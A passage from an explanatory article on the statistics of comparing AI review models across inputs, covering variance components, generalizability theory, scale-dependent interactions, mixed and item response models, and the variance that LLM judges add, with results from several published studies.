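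The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero. This makes the estimates too large on average, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the positive ones unchanged. The original estimate is worth reporting beside the zero, because a value just below zero is unremarkable but a large negative one suggests a problem with the assumptions.

Software may give different numbers for the same table, and neither set is a mistake. Restricted maximum likelihood, the default in the SAS procedure that the Purdue lecture demonstrates, does not allow negative variances. For the worked table, it sets the input variance to zero and re-estimates the other components, which lowers the interaction from 2.75 to 2.08 and raises the model variance from 0 to 0.17.

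A third answer comes from a disagreement over definitions. In many textbooks, when the models are fixed and the inputs are random, the interactions for each input must sum to zero over the models. The input variance is then (2 − 0.5) / 6 = +0.25. UCLA (2007) notes that most software does not impose this restriction, and according to the Purdue lecture, statisticians do not fully agree on when to use it. With the restriction, the input variance describes how much the average score of these three models varies from input to input. Without it, the variance describes what an input adds to every model's score, apart from the interactions. The choice doesn't affect the tests of the model effect or the interaction, so a team choosing a reviewer can ignore it unless the team is comparing input variances from two programs.

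### Shares, components and partial eta squared

Published studies describe the size of an interaction in several ways, and the results can look contradictory. All the figures below come from the worked table:

| Source | Share of the sum of squares | Variance component | Share of the components | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Input | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
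| Interaction | 60% | 2.75 | 85% | 0.86 |
| Run error | 10% | 0.5 | 15% | |

A share of the sum of squares is the simplest measure to compute, but it describes only the table at hand and depends heavily on the table's shape. In a table the size of Lee's, with 14 models, 294 questions and one run per cell, the interaction has 13 × 293 = 3,809 of the 4,115 degrees of freedom. If every score were pure chance, the interaction would still account for about 93% of the sum of squares, and the models for 0.3%. A finding that the choice of model explains under 1% of the variation may therefore reflect the number of questions more than the differences between models.

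A variance component corrects for this by subtracting the part of each mean square that comes from other sources. It estimates what would happen with a new draw of inputs, so it is the right measure for predicting how a model will perform on future work or how many inputs a larger test needs.

Partial eta squared divides an effect's sum of squares by that sum plus the run error sum of squares. For models, this is 12 / (12 + 6) = 0.67. Each effect has its own denominator, so the values are not shares of a common total and can add up to more than 1, as they do here. The model effect looks large on this measure, but its variance component is zero. The two measures differ because partial eta squared compares the models on these four inputs with run noise as the only source of error, as the F of 12 does, while the variance component corresponds to the F of 1.

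The p-value doesn't measure the size of an interaction either. An interaction with a standard deviation of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale (a variance of about 0.02) would be too small to matter to any team. But with 100 runs per cell and a run variance of 0.5, the expected F would be about (0.5 + 100 × 0.02) / 0.5 = 5, which is highly significant in a table of three models and four inputs. A reader needs the mean squares and the number of runs per cell to judge whether a significant interaction is large enough to matter.

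### Generalizability theory

This way of using the analysis of variance comes from generalizability theory, the subject of Brennan's module. In older test theory, a score was a true score plus a single random error. Lee Cronbach and colleagues split that error into its sources, beginning with a 1963 article. Brennan describes their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, as the first comprehensive treatment. Brennan's textbook followed in 2001. Song, Lee and Jiao rely on it to analyze scores from language models, as do Boustanifar and Mansouri.

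Generalizability theory divides the work into two studies. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from a crossed table, and a decision study uses them to predict how precise another design would be. For example, a decision study can use the results of a small pilot to calculate how many code changes and reports a full comparison needs. Because the aim is to plan and decide, the theory gives estimates of the components priority over F tests.

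It also requires the investigator to specify what the scores should generalize to. In Brennan's essay example, with three prompts and two raters, the variance between students is 0.25. The interaction between students and prompts, averaged over the three prompts, adds 0.05, and the other sources of error that affect the students' ranking add 0.04. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that would carry over to a repeat of the test. If a repeat would use new prompts, the 0.05 is error and the coefficient is 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. If it would use the same prompts, each student's strength on those prompts is part of what the test measures, and the same data give a coefficient of 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88.

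For the three models in the worked table, the coefficient is 0 if the four inputs are random and 0.92 if they are fixed. Both come from the two F values, since the coefficient equals 1 − 1/F. If a leaderboard's ranking is described as "92% reliable", that figure could be the fixed version, which doesn't measure whether the ranking would hold on a team's own documents.

The theory also distinguishes relative decisions, which depend only on ranking, from absolute decisions, which depend on the score itself. Choosing the best of three models on the same inputs is a relative decision, so the difficulty of the inputs cancels out. Deciding whether a model scores at least 7 on average is an absolute decision, and a sample of inputs that is easy by chance could lift the model over the threshold. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, seven models rated earnings calls, which take the place of the students.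 The models' average score had a mean coefficient of 0.84 for ranking the calls and 0.72 for absolute scores. For ratings of corporate integrity, the coefficients were 0.76 and 0.51.

### With only one run per cell

If the team had saved only the 12 cell means instead of the individual runs, the model and input effects would be the same. The table would still have an interaction line, with a mean square of 3, but no run-error line, because one number per cell leaves no degrees of freedom for it. The mean square of 3 is the sum of the interaction variance (2.75) and half the run variance (0.25), but the team could not separate the two from the cell means alone.

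Boustanifar and Mansouri's study has this limitation because each model scored each call once. On average, 32.2% of the variance in their scores was specific to a combination of model and call, and they state that this figure mixes chance with real differences in interpretation. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had several judges rate replies to 1,000 conversations, but averaged the ratings over the conversations before the analysis. Their equation has separate terms for interaction and error, but one average per cell isn't enough to separate the two. Their agreement coefficients don't require this separation, but measuring the interaction would require the unaveraged ratings.

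With random inputs, the test for the model effect is still valid, because its divisor should contain both the interaction and the run error, and the remaining line contains exactly those two. The 12 cell means give F = 3/3 = 1 with p = 0.42, as before. A team doesn't need repeated runs to learn whether one model is better on average over a population of inputs, but it does need them to test for an interaction or to compare the models on a fixed set of inputs. Course notes such as LibreTexts' *Two-factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)* suggest assuming that there is no interaction, which makes the rest of the analysis possible, but whether there is an interaction is what the team wants to find out.

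Repeated scores can also come from changing the prompt instead of rerunning it. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 models rate interviews with 189 people, using five wordings, three answer formats and two views of the transcript. Lin computed each score from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, without sampling any. Each pairing of model and person therefore had 30 scores, which let Lin estimate the interaction between model and person separately from the effects of wording and format. The interaction made up an estimated 8.1% of the variance. The 30 scores show whether a model's rating of a person holds up when the prompt changes, which is arguably more useful than knowing whether it holds up when the same prompt is run again.

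Task types can also help separate the interaction from noise, if the team chose them in advance. In the 12 cell means, the differences between code and reports account for the whole interaction sum of squares, and the gaps between models are the same for every input within a type. Noise large enough to produce the differences between types would almost certainly have made the gaps vary within each type too.

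Without any such grouping, the statistician John Tukey's test of 1949 can still detect one kind of interaction. It uses a single degree of freedom, and it works when each interaction is proportional to the model effect multiplied by the input effect. Suppose the strongest model leads the weakest by 0.8 points on the easiest input and by 3.2 on the hardest, with the lead growing steadily in between. The models' scores fan out as the inputs get harder, and Tukey's test is good at finding that pattern. Its numerator is

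(sum of score × model effect × input effect)² ÷ (sum of squared model effects × sum of squared input effects).

For the worked table, the numerator is zero. Each model's average score on code 1 and report 2 is one point higher than its average on code 2 and report 1, so the first sum equals the sum of the three model effects, which is zero by definition. The test therefore detects no interaction in this table, although the analysis with two runs per cell gave F = 12.

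That failure matters because a fan usually leaves the best model in first place on every input, so Tukey's test is most sensitive to the interactions that give a team the least reason to change models. It can miss a complete reversal of the models' ranking between code and reports. *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test* (Šimeček and Šimečková, 2012) measured this weakness by simulating tables with 10 rows and either 10 or 50 columns. Tukey's test did well when the interaction was a product of the two main effects. When the interaction depended on the rows' effects and on a property of the columns unrelated to their averages, the test failed, even with a strong interaction and 50 columns. The paper's modified test fits the row and column effects together with the interaction and detects far more of these cases, although in small tables it needs a correction to keep the false positive rate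 at 5%.

Šimeček and Šimečková also tried more general tests. Johnson and Graybill's test measures the share of the leftover variation that fits a single pattern, in which one number per model is multiplied by one number per input. In the worked table, that share is 100%, the highest possible, because A and B are mirror images and C is flat. But in a table of three models and four inputs, chance alone produces a share above 98.7% one time in twenty, so the pattern has to be almost perfect to be significant. With one real run per cell and a run variance of 0.5, the share would usually be below that threshold, and the team would miss an interaction that a second run per cell makes obvious.

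## When scores are pass or fail, or come from a judge

Many tests of review models score each run as pass or fail, for example by whether it finds a planted error or reaches the right verdict. A team can convert the passes to percentages and apply analysis of variance, but percentages violate its assumption that run errors are about equally large in every cell. If a model passes with probability p, the variance of a single run is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.034 at 96.4%. The resulting intervals can also include impossible scores. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of a mean of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%.

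A less obvious problem is that the units can determine whether the table contains an interaction at all.

### Percentage points or odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. Suppose model B has three times model A's odds on every input:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
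| Input 1 | 50% (odds 1) | 75% (odds 3) | 25 | 1.10 |
| Input 2 | 90% (odds 9) | 96.4% (odds 27) | 6.4 | 1.10 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Tripling the odds always adds 1.10 to the log-odds, so this table has an interaction in percentage points but none in log-odds. There can also be an interaction in log-odds but none in percentage points. If B scores 60% and A scores 50% on one input, and B scores 95% and A scores 85% on another, the gap is ten points on both inputs, but in log-odds it is 0.41 on the first and 1.21 on the second.

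Which scale to use depends on what the team wants to know. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14. A driver who wants to arrive early should count minutes. Likewise, a team that wants to catch errors should count errors, so it should compare scores in percentage points. B catches 25 more errors per hundred on inputs like the first and about six more on inputs like the second, and that difference matters if B costs more. The log-odds help explain the difference. B is not especially suited to the first kind of input, but has less room to improve on the second.

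### Why a reversal survives rescaling

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions depend on the scale. The paper is about memory experiments, but the argument applies to any score. If A leads on code and B leads on reports, each still leads after any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. The gap, A's score minus B's, stays positive on code and negative on reports, so the two gaps can never be equal and the interaction remains. If A leads on both inputs, stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another may make the gaps equal, which removes the interaction.

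Loftus also counts a reversal in the order of the inputs as a crossover. Suppose A scores 80% on code and 60% on reports, while B scores 50% on code and 55% on reports. Code is easier than reports for A and harder for B, so no rescaling removes this interaction. But A is better at both, so this crossover gives the team no reason to use two models.

In larger tables, an interaction can be impossible to remove even though nothing reverses. One of Loftus's invented tables, relabelled here as three models and three inputs, shows how:

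| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model P | 10% | 35% | 55% |

R is best and P is worst on every input, so R is the model to use throughout. Even so, no rescaling can turn every score into a model's part plus an input's part. R on input 2 beats Q on input 3, and Q on input 1 beats P on input 2. If the rescaled scores were such sums, adding these two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides would imply that R on input 1 beats P on input 3. But R scores 50% on input 1, and P scores 55% on input 3.

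Rescaling the scores doesn't remove a reversal, but it can change which model has the higher average. Suppose A scores 50% and 99% on two inputs, and B scores 60% and 95%. B has the higher average percentage, 77.5% against 74.5%. A has the higher average in log-odds, 2.30 against 1.67, because the step from 95% to 99% is large on that scale. The team should therefore choose its scale before it sees which model comes out ahead on each.

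### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model is the usual replacement for the analysis of variance when scores are pass or fail. ("Model" here means a statistical formula.) It splits the log-odds of success into the same parts as before:

log-odds of success = overall level + model effect + input effect + interaction.

The formula has no separate term for run error, because the probability of success already determines how much single runs vary. It is called "mixed" because it usually treats the review models as fixed and the inputs as a random sample. The random effects also pull extreme estimates back towards the rest of the table. Without them, a cell with ten passes in ten runs would have infinite log-odds if the team calculated them directly.

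*New Report*, which NIST published to introduce its own work on these methods, applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the methods gave narrower intervals than plain averages for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. They require more assumptions, though the fitted formula provides some ways to check them. The analysis also estimated how hard each question was for the language models, and these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. A team that wants to group inputs by difficulty therefore has reason to be wary of relying on its own sense of what is hard.

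A statistical model can include an input effect without allowing for an interaction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a logistic mixed model on expert assessments of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The model had only a term for each reviewer and a random effect for each paper, so the gap between two reviewers, in log-odds, had to be the same on every paper. The analysis confirmed that AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer but were less often factually correct. This result can help in choosing a reviewer overall, but it can't show whether a different reviewer would be better for some papers.

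A team can find that out by adding a random effect for each combination of model and input if it has repeated runs, or a term for each combination of model and task type if it wrote the types down in advance.

### Rasch and two-parameter models

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses closely related formulas. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the Rasch model is

log-odds = θ + β,

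where θ is the model's overall ability and β is the easiness of the input. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each input:

log-odds = a × (θ + β), with a greater than zero.

Suppose two models differ in ability by 1. Under the Rasch model, the better one leads by 1 in log-odds on every input, the same pattern as in the table of tripled odds but with a different gap. Under the two-parameter model, it leads by 0.5 on an input with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 2 on an input with a discrimination of 2. Because the gap varies, this is an interaction even in log-odds. But since the discriminations are positive, the model with the higher ability still has the higher chance of success on every input. Neither formula can represent a model that is better than another at code and worse at reports.

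*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) fits a two-parameter model to leaderboard results for 2,211 language models. It does not allow negative discriminations, so that higher ability always means a higher chance of success. Allowing them would not help a team much, since a negative discrimination reverses the whole ranking on that input and puts the weakest model first. Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter for guessing, which sets a floor on the chance of success. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets this floor at one divided by the number of options, which would be 50% for an accept-or-reject verdict. The floor narrows the gaps between models on hard inputs, much as the 100% ceiling does on easy ones, but it does not change their order.

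A leaderboard based on these formulas therefore provides no evidence that its top model is the best on every input, because the formulas would produce that result whatever the data were.

### A map of models and questions

Luo and colleagues use a third formula, the latent space item response model, which does allow reversals:

log-odds = θ + β − distance.

The method uses the scores to estimate a position for every model and question on a two-dimensional map. A model does better on the questions near it. Suppose models A and B both have θ = 1, and a code question and a report question both have β = 0. If A is at distance 0 from the code question and 2 from the report question, it has a 73% chance of success on the code question and a 27% chance on the report question. If B is at distance 2 from the code question and 0 from the report question, its chances are 27% and 73%.

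The study fitted this formula to the results of 1,348 models on the 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Questions from the same task often formed separate clusters, and in several tasks the clusters matched the correct answers. In a task about following directions, the 145 questions whose answer was "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer was "Yes" formed another. To measure this, the study counted how many of each question's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer, and compared the result with random shuffles of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the yes-or-no questions scored 0.96, the true-or-false questions 0.89, and the questions answered with a letter 0.37.

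The next step was to give each model an extra term for each possible correct answer, such as a bonus on questions whose answer was "Yes". The agreement for yes-or-no questions fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the bonus could differ by task. So part of the apparent affinity between models and questions depended on which answer was correct. Leaving these bonuses out of the scores also changed the ranking. Of the Phi and DeepSeek models with nearly equal totals, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Those moves were unusually large, since the median model moved 61 places, or 22 when the bonuses could differ by task.

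A second experiment compared two scoring methods using the same prompts, with 18 models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. The evaluator picked each model's answer by comparing the probabilities of either the option letters or the options' full text. Scoring by letter increased the agreement by 0.06 with 17 of the models (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09) and by 0.09 with all 18. Preferences for particular letters do not seem to be the main explanation, because when the letters were reassigned, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. The order of the options did not change, so models may still have preferred certain positions in the list.

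Only part of the interaction came from the answer labels. In a subset of 100 models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map to a formula that already had terms for each task and correct answer reduced the prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten repetitions. Chance differences between single runs can't improve predictions of hidden scores, so prediction is a useful check when a large table has only one run per cell, although it doesn't show which models to use for which work.

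The 1,348 models also provide less information than their number suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the same leaderboard are modified or merged copies of a few base models, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

Review models can have a tendency to accept or to reject that is similar to the "Yes" bonus, as the lenient and strict code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* did. A team analyzing verdicts should add a term for the correct verdict or report each model's accuracy separately on sound and flawed inputs. Subtracting the bonus doesn't necessarily improve the ranking, though. In the 18-model experiment, removing the letter effects lowered the correlation with the ranking based on full-text scoring from 0.98 to 0.90.

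### The judge as a source of variance

When a person or another language model grades the reviews, the score also depends on the grader. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) extended the Rasch model with terms for the grader. GPT-4, a trained classifier and three people graded what science teachers had written about classroom videos. The variance in the graders' severity, on the log-odds scale, was 0.25 for the task of analysing the pupils' thinking and 6.34 for the task of assessing how the teacher in the video responded, which leaves more to interpretation. GPT-4 was the most lenient grader on both tasks.

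General leniency does little harm in a comparison, because it raises every review model's score. The danger is a judge that is lenient towards one of them. Anand measured this by having nine model judges score 42 systems, each a language model with a particular prompt, on a scale from 0 to 5. The error variance of a system's average, for the purpose of comparing it with others, is

σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ).

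Here s stands for system, i for input and j for judge, and the n's are the numbers of inputs, judges and runs of each judge. The first term is the interaction between systems and inputs, which also appears in the earlier planning formula. The second is the interaction between systems and judges. The third covers a judge's preferences for a particular system on a particular input, and the last is chance variation when the judge scores the same answer again.

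The second term is the only one without nᵢ. For example, suppose a judge scores long reviews higher and model A writes long ones. A gets the same bonus on every input, so averaging over more inputs doesn't reduce it. Only adding other judges, which may not share this bias, can reduce it.

With one judge on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions, the smallest difference between two systems that is significant at the 5% level (1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))) is 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. The components imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions. Using three judges on 30 questions would lower it to about 0.43, compared with about 0.53 for one judge on 90 questions, which takes the same number of judgements.

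The same limit applies to the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited inputs, it cannot exceed σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)). Anand calls this the ceiling and calculates it for two panels. The main panel has six current judges, and the larger one adds a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a duplicate of one of the six reached through another provider.

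| Questions | Ceiling, six judges | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (six / nine) | Smallest detectable difference, nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 / 25 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 / 7 | 0.58 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 / 2 | 0.71 |
| Screened set | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 / 2 | 1.24 |

The number of judges needed is based on 30 questions, each scored three times by each judge, and the detectable difference is based on 30 questions scored once by one judge. With current judges, only MT-Bench falls below the customary 0.8, and its interval of 0.68 to 0.87 means it could well be on either side. The large detectable difference on the screened set, whose questions were chosen because systems differed on them, is less of a problem than it looks, because average scores there span 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Published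 improvements are often smaller than any of these detectable differences. Anand collected 60 improvements from papers, and their median was 0.28 points on the same scale.

A single judge can also create an interaction between models and inputs, which is a more serious problem for a team deciding whether to split its work. On MT-Bench, the variance of the interaction between systems and questions was 0.286, and the part specific to one judge was another 0.267. Scores from one judge can't separate the two, so nearly half of the interaction in them would come from the judge. Running the judge again would not reveal this, because a judge that consistently favors certain styles gives similar scores each time. More inputs won't reveal it either if the judge scores A's style higher in code reviews and B's style higher in report reviews.

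The second judge should therefore be a different model. The duplicate reached through another provider showed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as distinct current models. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them.

### Scoring instructions and pairwise judging

Better instructions can help as much as extra judges. Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data from eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the reference answers, but a team can easily give them to its own judge.

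Asking judges which of two answers is better helped even more. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared each of 12 systems with the same baseline on 24 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Anand compares this with ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 for scoring one answer at a time. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the pairwise method, because the range leaves out the best results of the six current judges, which reached 0.929 on one set of questions while scoring answers one at a time.

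Pairwise judging favors the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the shift was 25 points. Because the size of this bias varies between systems, the team has to show every pair in both orders. Even with a high ceiling, the team needs many inputs. With one judge and both orders, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 points with 30 questions and 10.1 with 500.

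Order can also matter in ordinary scoring, if a judge grades several reviews in sequence and earlier reviews affect later scores. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, show that shuffling the order and averaging the scores still identifies the best item, provided the items are not too close. The same method can give the wrong answer when comparing groups of items, because the judge's scores are not a linear function of quality. Comparing code reviews with report reviews is a group comparison, so it needs a formula that accounts for this nonlinearity.

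Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of articles from ten to 50. The coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Which analysis for which data

| Scores | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Marks on a wide scale, all cells filled, at least two runs | Analysis of variance |
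| Pass or fail | Logistic mixed model |
| A few ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Ordinal regression with random effects |
| Shares between 0% and 100% | Beta regression, or logistic if the share counts separate errors |
| Preferences between two reviews | Bradley–Terry model with a term for position |
| Hundreds of models, one run per cell | Latent space model, checked on hidden scores |

The methods matched to scores other than plain marks mostly follow *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on statistical methods for evaluating LLMs. The Bradley–Terry model estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. Like the Rasch model, it gives the same ranking for every input unless the team adds terms for task types. Whenever judges produce the scores, the analysis needs to include the judge as a further factor, with at least two judges.

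A permutation test is a good check on any of these methods for whether the gap between two models depends on the task type. The team subtracts B's score from A's for each input, shuffles the labels "code" and "report" among the inputs many times, and counts how often the average gaps for the two labels differ by at least as much as they did with the real labels. In the earlier example, A beat B on 18 of 20 code changes and lost on 17 of 20 reports. Only about two shuffles in a million would label at least 18 of A's wins as code. The test doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but its result depends on the scale of the scores, so it will also detect differences between gaps that would disappear on another scale.

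The team can compute intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on inputs drawn at random, with replacement, from the original ones. Each input has to be drawn with all its runs. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a reanalysis of a mathematics benchmark that generates several versions of each problem, resampled whole problem templates 2,000 times because versions of one problem are not independent evidence. A bootstrap over inputs still leaves out uncertainty from the judges, and in Anand's data its margins were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

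Tables with missing cells need a mixed model, because the sums of squares in an analysis of variance no longer divide uniquely among the effects. *The effect of non-communicative eye movements on joint attention*, an eye-tracking study, used mixed models partly because they treat each trial as an observation and can handle uneven numbers of observations. Mixed models can't correct for missing scores that would have been unusually low, as when one LLM runs out of space on the longest reports.

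## How large the interactions measured so far are

Researchers who evaluate search engines have applied the analysis of variance to tables like these since the 1990s. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, every search system answers the same set of topics, and assessors judge whether the documents it finds are relevant. The scores measure quality, with search systems in place of review models and topics in place of inputs. *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data* (Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein, 1995) found that scores varied more between topics than between systems. A group of systems with no significant differences among them could include more than half of the entries.

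Each system in these tables had one score per topic, so the interaction was indistinguishable from error. *Blind Men and Elephants* (Banks, Over and Zhang, 1999) reviewed six ways of analysing TREC results, including analysis of variance and item response theory, and concluded that none had yielded much new insight. In *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees, Samarov and Soboroff (2017) got repeated scores by splitting the document collection at random and scoring each system on every part. This let them estimate the interaction separately from error, which narrowed the confidence intervals and revealed more significant differences between systems. The narrower intervals apply only to the topics in the collection, because the interaction still counts as error for new topics, as it does with any random sample of inputs.

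### Interactions in ratings

Of the recent studies, Boustanifar and Mansouri's earnings-call study is the most similar to a team's own table, because all seven models scored the same long documents, although the scores are ratings. Averaged over the thirteen measures, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, differences between models for 33.4%, and the remainder for 32.2%. Each model scored each call only once, so the remainder includes chance as well as the interaction, and the interaction alone could be much smaller.

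The average hides large differences between the measures:

| Measure | Call | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Political risk (five models) | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% |
| Management clarity | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| Share of specific words | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |

Nearly all the rows use the same models and calls and differ only in the question asked. Sentiment scores varied mostly with the text, while integrity scores varied mainly because some models scored everyone higher than others did. Sentiment and uncertainty have almost the same remainder, but uncertainty scores are far less comparable between models because some models give much higher scores overall.

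The model share for political risk depends on which models are included. Claude and Qwen scored more than 99% of the calls 0.00, while the other five models scored 12% to 42% of them above zero. Boustanifar and Mansouri dropped Claude and Qwen from that measure, so the small model share of 4.9% covers only the other five. Qwen's 0.00 for the Best Buy call, which was full of talk about tariffs, was the same score it gave nearly every company.

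The last row comes from a simple task in which each model was told to count names, dates, amounts of money and other specific items, and divide by the number of words. The median count per call was 12 for the OpenAI model and 100 for Gemini. The models' word counts were also wrong, ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from miscounted words, which a line of ordinary code would have prevented.

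Measuring how much of such a remainder is real interaction requires running the models more than once. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how masculine or feminine it is. Each model rated each word five times, for 74.9 million ratings in all. This is also rating data. On average, the interaction between model and word made up 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. Differences between words that all the models shared made up 32.1%, and the remaining 51.0% came from differences in the models' general rating levels and from chance.

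Chance cannot explain the 16.9%. Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data with no interaction 100 times for each scale, and their analysis never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to an interaction. But they sampled the models at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off or set low, which probably made the ratings noisier than those from a careful review. With less noise, the same interaction would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

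They also describe the interaction as individuality that response bias cannot explain, which is a little too strong. The analysis removes each model's average rating, but not differences in how much of the scale each model uses. Suppose one model rates two words 1 and 9, and another rates them 3 and 7. Both average 5 and put the words in the same order, but each of the four ratings still has an interaction of one point in size. Some of the 16.9% may come from such differences, but probably not all of it, because a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from those of other models. If the models differed only in how much of the scale they used, both sets of deviations should have predicted about equally well.

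Lin cautions that an interaction between participant and model can mean either that the models rank participants differently or that they use the scale differently. In Lin's study of depression ratings, differences between the 11 models accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the 189 participants accounted for only 10.5%. The interaction between participant and model accounted for 8.1%. This figure excludes sampling noise and covers only the interaction that persists on average when the wording and format change.

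The interaction between the model and the answer format was almost twice as large, at 15.8%. For example, asking for a digit instead of a letter raised some models' scores relative to others'. A study that used a single format could not have separated this effect from a general difference between the models.

With all 11 models, the variance between models was 2.8 times the variance between participants. Lin also left out one developer's models at a time to check how far this result depended on the choice of models, and the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 6.3. All the models were open, some with as few as 3 billion parameters, so stronger models might well give a ratio outside that range.

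### Effects on conclusions and decisions

A percentage of variance is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the difference. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested this by repeating a standard financial study once for each model. They used the model's scores to explain how a company's share price moved around the call, after allowing for company size and several other factors. They first standardised each model's scores to the same mean and spread, so that neither leniency nor a habit of giving extreme scores could affect the result. Any difference between the models therefore had to come from the remainder.

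A sentiment score one standard deviation higher went with an extra return of 0.9 percentage points when Qwen did the scoring and 1.4 when Gemini did. All seven models' estimates were clearly positive, but a formal test rejected the hypothesis that they were equal. Sentiment had the smallest remainder of the thirteen measures, yet the choice of model still changed the estimate by about half. Chance variation within single runs may explain some of the gap, since noisier scores pull an estimate like this towards zero.

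For climate risk, the estimates ran from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's was significant. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that three researchers using different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure. This goes beyond their results, because no measure had significant effects in both directions. They also ran 89 of these regressions, so we would expect a few isolated significant results by chance alone. The less dramatic sentiment result is better evidence that the model matters.

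If the models disagreed because a call was ambiguous, financial analysts and investors should disagree about it too, but they found no sign of this in analysts' forecasts, trading volume or price swings. They also could not predict well where the models would disagree. The measure being scored and four facts about the company explained 17.6% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the industry, the quarter, several features of the text and the similarity of the models' written justifications raised this only to 20.5%. Length and vocabulary may therefore be of little help in recognising contentious documents.

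Lin compared 880 raters, each a model with a particular wording, format and way of scoring. The reference was participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire, so part of the study measures the quality of the ratings. Lin used the AUC, the chance that a rater gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person above the questionnaire's threshold than to one below it. Two raters built on different models had nearly identical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but when their scores were turned into decisions, one would have flagged 24 out of 100 people for further assessment and the other 80.

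Most of that gap comes from differences in leniency, which adjusting a cut-off would remove. Lin therefore also made every rater select the same number of people. Among a large group of raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, any two then disagreed on 18% of participants, compared with 40% before. When only the model changed, the median disagreement was 25%. So an interaction that accounts for only 8.1% of the variance can go with a different decision for one person in four, although other interactions also contribute to that figure, such as the one between model, person and wording. The 25% figure also doesn't show that different models suit different patients, because the raters disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of participants, more than they disagreed with each other.

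### Interactions in quality scores

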